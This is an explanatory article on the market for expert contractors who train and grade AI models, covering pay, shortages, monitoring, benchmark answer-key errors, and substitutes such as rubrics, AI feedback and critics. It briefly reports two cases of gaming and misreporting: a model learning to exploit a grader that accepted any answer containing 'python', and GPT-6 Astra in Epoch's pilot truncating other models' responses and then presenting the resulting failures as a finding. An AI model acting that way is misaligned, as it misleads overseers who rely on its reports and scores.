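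At $85 an hour, $28 million a week buys about 330,000 hours of work, equivalent to just over 8,000 full-time jobs. That is a small amount of labour for a company that works for most of the leading developers, and tiny compared with what qualified people in the US could supply. Just 3% of active US physicians could supply as many hours by working 11 hours a week, though they could supply only medical knowledge.

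A network of millions is still useful as a recruiting list. One founder told Barber and Denain that the established data vendors are useful mainly because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could by hiring.

Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to increase its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Even two orders of magnitude would take it from 30,000 contractors to three million. Mercor couldn't reach that number even if every American doctorate holder and physician signed up, so it would have to recruit far more people from other occupations and other countries.

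### How supply runs out in a narrow field

An invented example shows why a large total can coexist with a local shortage. Suppose that 5,000 people are qualified in some field, that 5% of them are willing to do this work, that each of those gives it five hours a week, and that a finished task takes ten hours. The whole field then produces

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 5}{10} = 125 \text{ tasks a week}$$

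Allergy and immunology is about this size in the US. The other numbers are illustrative, although five hours a week is within the range of Mercor's averages. The same assumptions give very different results for a large profession and an even smaller field.

| Field | Qualified people in the US | Willing, at 5% | Tasks per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active physicians | 1,044,078 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
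| Allergy and immunology | 5,009 | 250 | 125 |
| Algebra and number theory | 2,400 | 120 | 60 |

The 2,400 number theorists are 30 years of doctorates at the 2024 rate, which leaves out those whose degrees have a more general label.

At 125 tasks a week, the field would need more than 15 weeks to make the 1,928 tasks that Mercor used to train one model in September. Making a separate set of that size for each of five developers would take about a year and a half. A developer would normally spread that many tasks over many fields, so the shortage matters mainly when a developer wants a model to be very good at one specialty.

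Quality control makes the shortage worse, because reviewers have to come from the same small group. If each task also takes a second expert two hours to solve blind, output falls from 125 tasks a week to 104. Longer tasks would reduce output much more. If writing one of the 100-hour tasks that Foody expects takes as long as doing it, the same group could produce only 12 or 13 a week.

Higher pay could offset a lot of this, even in a field this small, provided the experts aren't already fully occupied. If it raised the share willing to do the work from 5% to 15% and doubled the hours each of them worked, output would rise sixfold to 750 ten-hour tasks a week.

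### Is the shortage one of experts or of managers?

People who build training tasks often say that managing experts is harder than finding them. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard," but that managing them and controlling quality is. Another said their company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. A researcher said it was hard to find people who could oversee the work.

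Mercor seems to have had the same problem. In Wellfound's *Mercor careers*, the company says it is profitable partly because it couldn't hire good staff as fast as its revenue grew. It now has a little over 400 employees, or roughly one for every 75 contractors who work in a given week, and many of those employees must be engineers or salespeople.

Brazeal and Shimozawa describe how Mercor's workforce outgrew the systems used to manage it. Project leads recorded some completed tasks in spreadsheets outside the main system and issued the bonuses by hand, so they could forget a bonus or mistype the amount. Sending out the weekly pay started as a script that one engineer could run in a few minutes, but grew to take more than ten engineering hours a week. Mercor sells completed tasks, but its tools were inconsistent about when a task was complete.

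Falling pay suggests that experts are not scarce everywhere, since vendors would otherwise have to raise pay to keep them. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that, as a project went on, the requirements grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Vendors brought in new recruits to replace people who couldn't keep up. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, though the work was almost the same and she also had to find questions the model got wrong. Her second project had too little work for its contractors. When a manager announced new tasks in a chat channel, hundreds of people would rush to claim them before they ran out.

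Mercor has also cut pay on a large scale. After a project called Musen, which employed about 5,000 people, Mercor offered work on a new project at a lower rate. According to AI Productivity, the company said the new project had "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours. This helps people who kept running out of tasks, but a company afraid of losing its workers would not make such an offer.

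These examples mostly involve writers, editors and other people whose skills are fairly common. We can learn little from them about the supply of radiologists, or of programmers so specialised that Mercor looks for them by name. A few projects can have great difficulty finding experts even when most projects find them easily.

### Checking credentials and effort

Vendors check applicants largely by machine. According to Fortune, Mercor uses AI to interview them about their field, and its staff then review the interviews. Each interview lasts 20 minutes, according to Sacra. Katya also had to accept a background check and install monitoring software before she could start.

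An interview can confirm that someone knows the vocabulary and has the career they claim, but it is weaker evidence of their judgement. A vendor could learn more by having applicants mark a set of answers whose quality it already knows, which would estimate their *J* directly. In a narrow field, though, the vendor would first need a trusted expert to prepare the set.

One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a developer can be sure that contractors are "actually verified", but described no case of an impostor. The earlier pronoun study documented the problem on a small scale, since crowd workers who claimed expertise in English language did no better than those who didn't. Dzieza also interviewed an aspiring screenwriter who was assigned to record himself giving financial advice over the phone to a series of people. He had no way of knowing whether the recordings were meant to teach a model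 about finance, which would be alarming, or only how people talk.

The evidence is clearer that qualified people use chatbots to do the work. A retail specialist told Dzieza that her job was to write requests for an inventory dashboard that models would fail to build properly. The time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human.

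All the data vendors forbid AI-written work because they sell verified human knowledge. Their employees told Dzieza that keeping it out is a constant battle. It is hard to detect because the tasks can look good. It also weakens the checks described earlier. If the person who writes a task and the person who solves it blind both ask the same chatbot, they may agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The rubric then contains a repeatable error of the kind that does lasting harm in training.

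The monitoring software, Insightful, tracks what contractors do on their computers and times their work to the second. If they stop typing for a few minutes, it prompts them to say whether they have been working, and Mercor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. But the software measures activity, and an expert thinking hard about a case may not type for several minutes.

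It can also mislead managers about how long tasks take. Chris was afraid of losing his place on a project, so he read the instructions with the timer off. When he ran over the limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay. If many people do this, the recorded times will be too short, and managers who use them to set the next limit will set it too low. That puts more pressure on people to work unpaid or use a chatbot.

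In October 2026, the privacy group noyb (the European Centre for Digital Rights) brought legal complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks its workers, Euronews reported. If regulators restrict tracking, vendors will have to rely more on checking the work itself, which takes more expert time.

### Why experts stop, or never start

Cancelled and paused projects leave willing experts idle. Katya had worked on her first project for two days when it stopped, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mimi, a television screenwriter, heard every week for five weeks that her project was about to restart. Chris went months without work between periods of overtime.

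Vendors have limited control over this because they depend on a few customers. Makers of AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. If one of them changes its plans, thousands of people can lose work. A project the size of Musen would employ a sixth of Mercor's published weekly workforce. Experts with other options are unlikely to keep hours free for a project that may be cancelled, so unreliable demand probably drives away the busiest and most sought-after people first.

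A data breach can quickly interrupt demand for experts' work. In late March 2026, attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used software package, and may have obtained up to four terabytes of internal data, including contractors' personal information. Several customers, including Meta, paused their work with Mercor while it investigated, and contractors filed class-action lawsuits. Experts give the company identity documents and let it monitor their computers, so a breach gives them a good reason to hesitate before joining a vendor.

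The workers' legal status is also unsettled. Vendors generally treat experts as independent contractors, who lack the protections employees have. A proposed class action filed in California in May 2025 accuses Surge of misclassifying its annotators as contractors. No public ruling or settlement had followed by November 2026. If the workers won, vendors' costs would rise, but the jobs might also become secure enough to attract people who now stay away.

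Brazeal and Shimozawa write that, to pay people more reliably, Mercor now records who approved every bonus issued through its platform and shows contractors what they can expect to earn, and that questions about missing pay have fallen significantly. These changes help people get paid for work they have done, but they can't prevent a customer from cancelling the next project.

### Secrecy and employers' knowledge

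Experts often know little about what their work is for. Vendors give projects code names and call the customer only "the client". Contractors who work out who the client is aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows them to say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models, according to Dzieza. Secrecy protects developers' plans, but it means an expert can't put much about the work on a CV. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a model will serve other lawyers or the public also can't easily judge how much an answer should explain.

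Confidentiality also limits what experts can contribute. Foody thinks an AI agent needs to know a particular company's way of doing a task as well as the general method. An accountant can freely teach a model the rules of accounting, but employment contracts commonly forbid passing on an employer's files or internal methods. The most useful knowledge for automating office work may therefore belong to the expert's employer.

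Vendors partly get round this by using invented companies like those described earlier. The files made for these companies reflect a profession's habits without containing any real client's secrets, but they lack a real firm's quirks. One worker remembered making such files for 16 hours a day over several days. Mercor also works directly with businesses, which can authorise the use of their own workflows. Foody says that labs and businesses draw on the same network of experts, and that what Mercor learns from one helps with the other. Businesses may dislike this if the lessons come from their own methods and help a competitor.

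### Training a replacement

Many people who do this work expect it to destroy their usual jobs. An Emmy-winning documentary director told Mimi that the work felt like being handed a shovel to dig his own grave. Katie Williams, a video editor who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, joked to friends that she was training AI to take her job.

Longreads' summary of Dzieza's feature describes a system that extracts the expertise of a whole profession and then moves on to the next. An expert's work can end even while the vendor is growing, because a lawyer whose tasks no longer challenge the model can't switch to writing nursing tasks.

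Mercor argues that a great deal of work remains. Its *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI tests with an official list of 923 US occupations. Only 208 occupations had at least one activity covered by five or more test questions. These included 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 in the healthcare group that includes doctors and nurses. Mercor's researchers call the results provisional because they chose a small set of tests and left out those that leading models had already mastered. Some of the uncovered work may also be too physical, or too easy for current models, to need expert training data. Still, the map suggests that vendors could move between occupations for a long time, as long as they can recruit and manage new people for each one.

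It is hard to tell how many experts turn down the work because they are uneasy about it. The people Dzieza interviewed had all accepted the work, usually because they needed the money. Mimi is a single mother, and Chris had no other income. A surgeon or law partner with the same misgivings can ignore the recruiter's message, and nobody counts those refusals.

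## What happens when models match the experts who grade them

Higher pay might persuade the surgeon or the law partner to answer the recruiter, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. When models surpassed their graders in the past, developers hired people who knew more, but nobody knows more than the best specialists in a field. A developer can pay these specialists for more hours, or have several of them grade the same answer, but neither will correct a false belief they all share.

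A specialist's feedback doesn't become useless all at once, though, because a model can overtake a person at one kind of task and not at others.

### Solving, checking and comparing

Solving a problem, checking an answer and comparing two answers are different abilities, and a person who can no longer do the first may still be able to do the other two. For example, most people need many attempts to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but they can confirm that 83 and 97 work with a single multiplication. Choosing between 83 × 97 and 81 × 99 is easier still, because 81 × 99 must end in 9 and 8,051 ends in 1. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see that it fits the symptoms once a model names it, and can order a test to confirm or rule it out.

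Expert-written answers for a model to imitate are the first kind of feedback to lose value, because the expert has to solve the problem to write one. A model learns little about the subject from an answer worse than its own. The same is true of reference answers, which rubric writers and automatic graders depend on.

Checking an answer is enough to grade it pass or fail. Checking stays useful as long as the grader's *J* is positive, which is possible even if the grader can't solve the problem. Writing a rubric is harder than checking one answer because the writer has to foresee mistakes, and a model may use methods the writer wouldn't have thought of.

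Comparing asks the least of the grader. Suppose one of two answers is right, and a grader checks them separately, picks the one that passes, and tosses a coin if both pass or both fail. With a true positive rate of *t* and a false positive rate of *f*, the chance of picking the right answer is

$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \frac{1+J}{2}$$

The expert in the earlier example, with a *J* of 0.6, would pick the right answer 80% of the time, and the non-expert, with a *J* of 0.05, would do so 52.5% of the time. Real graders can do better than the formula predicts because they can focus on where the two answers differ. But a comparison also gives the model less information. If both replies to the bicarbonate question recommend the full 780 mEq, choosing between them doesn't correct the overdose.

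Checking isn't always easier than solving. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a contract contains a certain clause, but has to know what the contract should contain to notice that a necessary clause is missing. Good presentation also makes checking harder. *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* (Sands, 2026) describes research by the software company Atlassian in which reviewers were 22% less likely to catch flaws in drafts that AI had polished. At that rate, reviewers who would catch half the flaws in a rough draft would catch only 39% in a polished one.

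### Comparing professional work

OpenAI's GDPval test shows how well professionals can compare work when the model often outperforms their peers. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, and each takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts in the occupation compare a professional's work with a model's without knowing which is which, then choose the better one or call a tie.

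According to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), the leading model in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so the human work won 26%. Models have improved a great deal since, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

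The graders' 70.8% agreement rate gives a rough idea of their accuracy. If one piece of work in each pair was truly better and graders made independent mistakes, each grader must have been right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. By the formula above, that is a *J* of about 0.64. This estimate ignores ties, and graders may also agree because they share a taste for tidy formatting. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether the experts judged the work as a paying customer would or by its appearance. Even so, the agreement suggests that professionals can usefully compare work that is often better than their colleagues'.

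Human experts also still easily outperform models at some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as animating a set of earbuds or rendering a flat. Human evaluators decide whether the model's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. When GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, the top score on this index was 4%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from the software available to the models. Brand and Burnham found that programs such as Photoshop wouldn't run in one of the test set-ups. The projects are also much longer than GDPval's tasks, averaging 29 hours.

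### When the answer key is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam tests how well models solve problems, using about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools make the comparison somewhat unfair to the earlier models, but they can't account for most of the rise.

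The experts had made many mistakes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, reported that published research contradicted the reference answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers organised a review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, in which experts disagreed with the reference answer about 18% of the time. One reference answer gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting a fraction of a second, and theory predicts that it would be a solid.

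The makers' selection method probably made this worse. They kept a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a model is nearly always marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Of about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 stumped the models. If just 5% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer, and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but according to FutureHouse, reviewers didn't have to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

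Errors like these matter more as models improve. Suppose a reference answer is right 82% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and the two err independently and never give the same wrong answer. They would disagree on about 26% of questions, and the model would be right in 62% of those disagreements, so most of the answers marked wrong would be correct.

This key would still work well as a grader in training, with a *J* of 0.82. But developers look for tasks the model usually fails, so they collect more faulty questions as the model improves. Experts can still help by settling disagreements, which only requires them to weigh two answers and the evidence for each.

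The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, so the benchmark is still somewhat difficult even with a cleaner answer key.

### Research that a program can score

In some fields, a measurement can replace the expert's opinion. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, using eight unpublished AI research tasks such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested described an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran it on one processor and reported the result. The model then chose the next experiment, and this continued until it had used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours had passed.

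The researchers recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with processor time as this standard, so it needed about 17 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

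No expert had to judge these results, because a program scored each one on data the researcher hadn't seen. A model can keep learning from such scores long after it surpasses everyone who might have graded it. The same seems to be true of scientific programming, where Opus 5.5 improved working programs more than experts had on 86 of 100 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

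The experts were still better at checking their results. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the version with the scoring method hidden.

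The researchers classified 540 submissions from the models and found no truly new component in any of them. They found none in the experts' submissions either, 72% of which combined known methods.

Experts do better on problems that people have already worked on for a long time. In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human labour becomes better value than an AI agent at a budget of between $0 and $3,000. Each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour, so even the best models gained little more than 1% before people became better value. Contestants had already set 78 records by the starting point, so the easy improvements were gone, whereas the tasks in TasteVal were new. METR's test came before Opus 5.5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that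 model still describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

No program exists to score the choice of which problem to work on. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements and rated the proposals again. This produced 92 pairs of proposals with a fairly clear favourite. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for chance. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

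So models can beat experts at carrying out research while remaining worse at choosing between projects. But the measurements are biased, since a model that disagreed with the researchers in TASTE because its judgement was better would lose marks. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, because it scores models' proposals by their resemblance to what human researchers went on to publish. Tests like these can show that a model is approaching expert judgement, but not that it has surpassed it.

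### Checking a proof of 15,000 pages

Mathematicians have an unusually strict standard for a correct argument, but expert reviewers still miss errors in long ones. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry and proves that nothing is missing. The proof fills about 15,000 pages written by many people. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but one case had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close it until 2004, with more than 1,000 further pages.

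In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checkable version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote this version in 24 days. The agents found errors, most of them minor, that expert readers had missed in the published arguments.

A proof of 15,000 pages will almost inevitably contain errors. If careful reviewers missed one mistake per thousand pages, about 15 would remain. Better reviewers would miss fewer, but they would have to be extraordinarily reliable to bring that number close to zero.

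A proof checker, by contrast, is a fairly small program that confirms each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, as strictly on page 15,000 as on page 1. Unless the program has a bug, it accepts no invalid proofs. People still have to check that the definitions and the final statement in the computer's version mean what mathematicians mean by them, but they can do this without following the proof.

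Formal proof checkers remove the limit on checking in mathematics, because they can verify a proof without being able to find it. This is already useful because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and few mathematicians could grade work at that level across every branch of the subject. But a proof checker can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving, and it can't check claims that have no formal proof, such as a prediction that a patient will recover.

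### What a stronger reasoner still doesn't know

Better reasoning helps a model draw conclusions from the information it has been given, but it doesn't supply the several kinds of facts that experts know and nobody has given the model.

Models can miss professional habits that rarely appear in textbooks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents on 50 simulated tax cases. In one, Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024, asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters because sales are often delayed. The rule is public and the date takes only simple arithmetic to work out, but the agent missed the good adviser's habit of warning clients about deadlines they haven't asked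 about. Surge sells training data and has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one is easy to recognise.

Once an expert has put a habit like this into a rubric, a model can learn it, and the expert has to find another one. But experts may find it difficult to write everything down. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the complete written guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The best single model without extended reasoning matched the experts' labels only about 69% of the time on average. The guidelines may have left out things the experts took for granted, or the models, which are now old, may have been too weak to apply them.

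Other knowledge is specific to one employer. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do and graded them by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's house style, whereas a staff designer made a simple one. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, later found that these newer models didn't meet the employee standard either. GDPval can't reveal this weakness, because its tasks leave out a company's policies and strategy.

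Local knowledge doesn't explain all of Epoch's results. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding. A careful researcher should have caught that without knowing anything about Epoch. Some of the missing knowledge was also easy to supply. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

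Patients and clients know best what they want. Medical knowledge can't determine whether a particular person would accept a higher risk of bleeding in exchange for less knee pain. An experienced doctor knows what patients tend to choose and what they are reluctant to mention, which helps in writing realistic cases. But a developer who wants to know whether a reply respects patients' wishes may learn more from patients than from doctors.

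Finally, nobody can know the result of an experiment until someone runs it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Predicting no change from the previous experiment gave an average error of 0.608, where 1 is the typical change between experiments. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models had closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by around October 2030. For now, specialists who have run experiments know things that models can't work out, including details of failures they never published.

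### A doctorate or experience of the job

Little of this knowledge requires a doctorate. Epoch's designer needed to know what Epoch's charts look like, and Anna needed someone who had seen sales fall through. Patients need no qualification. In medicine and law, experience and qualifications are hard to separate, because people can't get the experience without first getting a licence.

A doctorate is most likely to matter in research, since earning one usually involves several years of choosing questions, running experiments and finding out which results were accidents. Experts outdid models at similar abilities in TasteVal and TASTE. But neither study compared people with doctorates to people who had done the same amount of research without one, so the advantage may come from the practice and not the degree.

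A doctorate most directly shows advanced knowledge of a subject, and models have been catching up fastest there, as their scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam show. The knowledge they still lack is spread across far more people, so it should be easier to find someone who has it, but what each person knows is worth less. A virologist's correction can improve answers for everyone who asks about that virus, while a lesson in Epoch's house style is of little use outside Epoch and becomes outdated when Epoch changes that style.

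## Ways to use fewer experts

Developers can rarely afford to have an expert grade every attempt a model makes, even when the expert knows something the model doesn't. Mechanize assumes that a task gets 320 attempts over five training runs. If an expert paid $130 an hour spent ten minutes grading each attempt, the grading would take 53 hours and cost about $7,000, at least three times the usual price of the task. Developers therefore have experts set up the grading, then use programs and other models to do most of it. The savings depend on how much of the expert's knowledge those programs and models capture.

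### Programs that check answers

The cheapest substitute for an expert is a program, which can score every attempt at almost no cost once someone has written the tests. Choosing the tests takes some care. If the task is to write code that works out someone's age, a test might ask for the age on 1 June 2026 of a person born on 10 March 1990, which is 36. Code that only subtracts the birth year from the current year passes this test, but it gives the wrong age for anyone whose birthday is still to come that year. A second test asking for the same person's age on 1 February 2026, which is 35, would catch the mistake.

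A few gaps in the tests may do little harm, as in the earlier experiment with leaky Python tests. A gap becomes dangerous when the model learns to exploit it, as happened when a grader accepted any answer containing the word "python".

In mathematics, a proof checker makes even tests unnecessary, and people only have to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

Few other professions have anything like this, but developers can combine programs with rubrics, as in the hospital version of the bicarbonate case. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that scored problems with a definite answer using programs and open-ended questions using rubrics. The combination worked better than either alone.

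### Models that apply rubrics

For open-ended work, instead of spending 53 hours marking all 320 attempts, an expert can write one rubric for a model to mark them with, then check a sample of the model's marks.

Some models are much less reliable markers than others. Before their training experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the majority verdict of three leading models on answers to 1,000 medical questions. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 92.6% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed on 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini, which is older and cheaper to run, agreed on 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%. It wrongly gave credit on 37.1% of all criteria and wrongly refused it on 1.0%, so a developer who used it to save money would often reward bad answers.

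GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the training runs, still made mistakes. Throughout the medical run, all three leading models rejected 15 to 21% of the criteria it had newly credited. The leading models aren't a perfect standard either, but they matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside grader. At intervals during training, they showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the model learns to meet the rubric. With a weak marker, the likelihood stopped rising partway through training, while the marker's scores kept climbing. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the point where the leading models gave their highest scores. A developer could use the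 peak to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't reveal that the rubric had left out a dangerous error, so someone who knows the subject still has to look for omissions.

### Models that write rubrics

Having a model write the rubric too would spare the expert the harder job. This is easiest when the model has a reference answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues used two older OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 items each. But any mistake in the reference answer passes into the rubric, as the doubtful base deficit did in the bicarbonate case.

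Without a reference answer, models have had much more trouble. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Seven models then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. These are the results for five of them:

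| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models' own rubrics helped very little. Generating more of them didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed at about 57%, but two criteria picked at random from the human rubric raised its score to 75.4%.

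In one example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded a reply that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked only the arithmetic, so it favoured a reply that assumed 3%. Noticing that a question lacks essential information is a large part of what experts do, and a rubric that doesn't check for this trains a model to make things up.

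The results probably overstate the gap on ordinary answers, because the researchers favoured pairs in which the worse answer looked better, for example by being longer or more neatly formatted. More than a third of the requests were general chat, so the experiment shows the value of a careful person more than that of a specialist. Newer models may write better rubrics.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that adding model-written rubrics often made a model judge less accurate on two standard tests. One system that combined a rubric writer with a judge did better with the judge alone. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human ones. Giving the model human rubrics for similar questions made its own more like them. Experts could therefore write a library of rubrics for a model to adapt to many more questions. But *RubricRAG* measured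 how closely the rubrics resembled human ones, which doesn't establish that they would train a model equally well.

### AI feedback from written principles

People can also replace the rubric for each question with one set of general principles, such as preferring the more honest answer or the one less likely to cause harm. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices, called AI feedback, train the reward model in place of human choices. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 called "constitutional AI". People still write and revise the principles and check the results, but they don't have to read every pair.

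On everyday tasks, AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback. In a 2023 experiment by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, models trained with either kind performed comparably at summarizing, helpful conversation and harmless conversation, according to a summary reproduced by the investment firm Amplify Partners. AI feedback helped even when the model giving it was no larger than the one being trained.

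General principles don't supply specialist knowledge, though. A model that follows a principle of avoiding harm may still choose the reply that orders all 780 mEq if it hasn't learned that the dose is dangerous. In the "no rubric" column of the table, GPT-4o-mini scores only 40.2% on hard pairs. The formula for comparisons in the previous section gives a *J* of about −0.20 for that score, so its feedback on such pairs would make a model worse.

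Broad judgements can catch faults that a detailed rubric misses. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges without a rubric used a seven-point scale, and medical training also lowered their scores by 1.10 points for relevance and 1.02 for overall quality. A developer could therefore use an expert's rubric to reward medical content and general principles to penalise padding.

AI feedback probably saves the most on matters of taste, because developers need many comparisons and most don't require a specialist. But the model's preferences may differ from those of the product's users. Amplify Partners doubts that models can reproduce users' varied and changing preferences, and expects developers to need human data for at least another decade.

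### AI critics

A critic is a model that points out possible errors in an answer and leaves a human grader to decide whether they are real. This can save an expert time, and it might let a less specialised person do some of the expert's work. In 2024 OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a critic that looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. According to an OpenAI figure quoted by Amplify Partners, people who had its help outperformed those who didn't 60% of the time. No effect would have given 50%, so the benefit was useful but modest.

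A critic helps only if it notices errors that the person would have missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about doctors who use a model for a second opinion. If the doctor and the model each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% still get through, and the doctor may be more confident than before.

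Some evidence suggests that people and models miss different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on research papers about microbes that cause cancer. A human evaluator had found four errors in how the papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three others that the evaluator had missed. Two of the errors it overlooked were in Venn diagrams. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), models flagged mistakes by human reviewers that could have caused a research review to lose relevant evidence. The number of errors is small, but in both cases the person and the model together did better than the person alone.

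Getting people to make good use of a critic is harder. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its assessments and asked experts how much they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which gives them a *J* of 0.34 as graders of the AI judge. After seeing the assessments, they seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI was wrong (21% of ratings) or right (17%).

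*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes the related difficulty of helping people judge an answer once they have seen the output of a system they know is usually right. One response is to limit the critic's role. After an experiment with two models on papers from a single venue, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) recommends using models to write review comments under human supervision, but not to score or screen papers.

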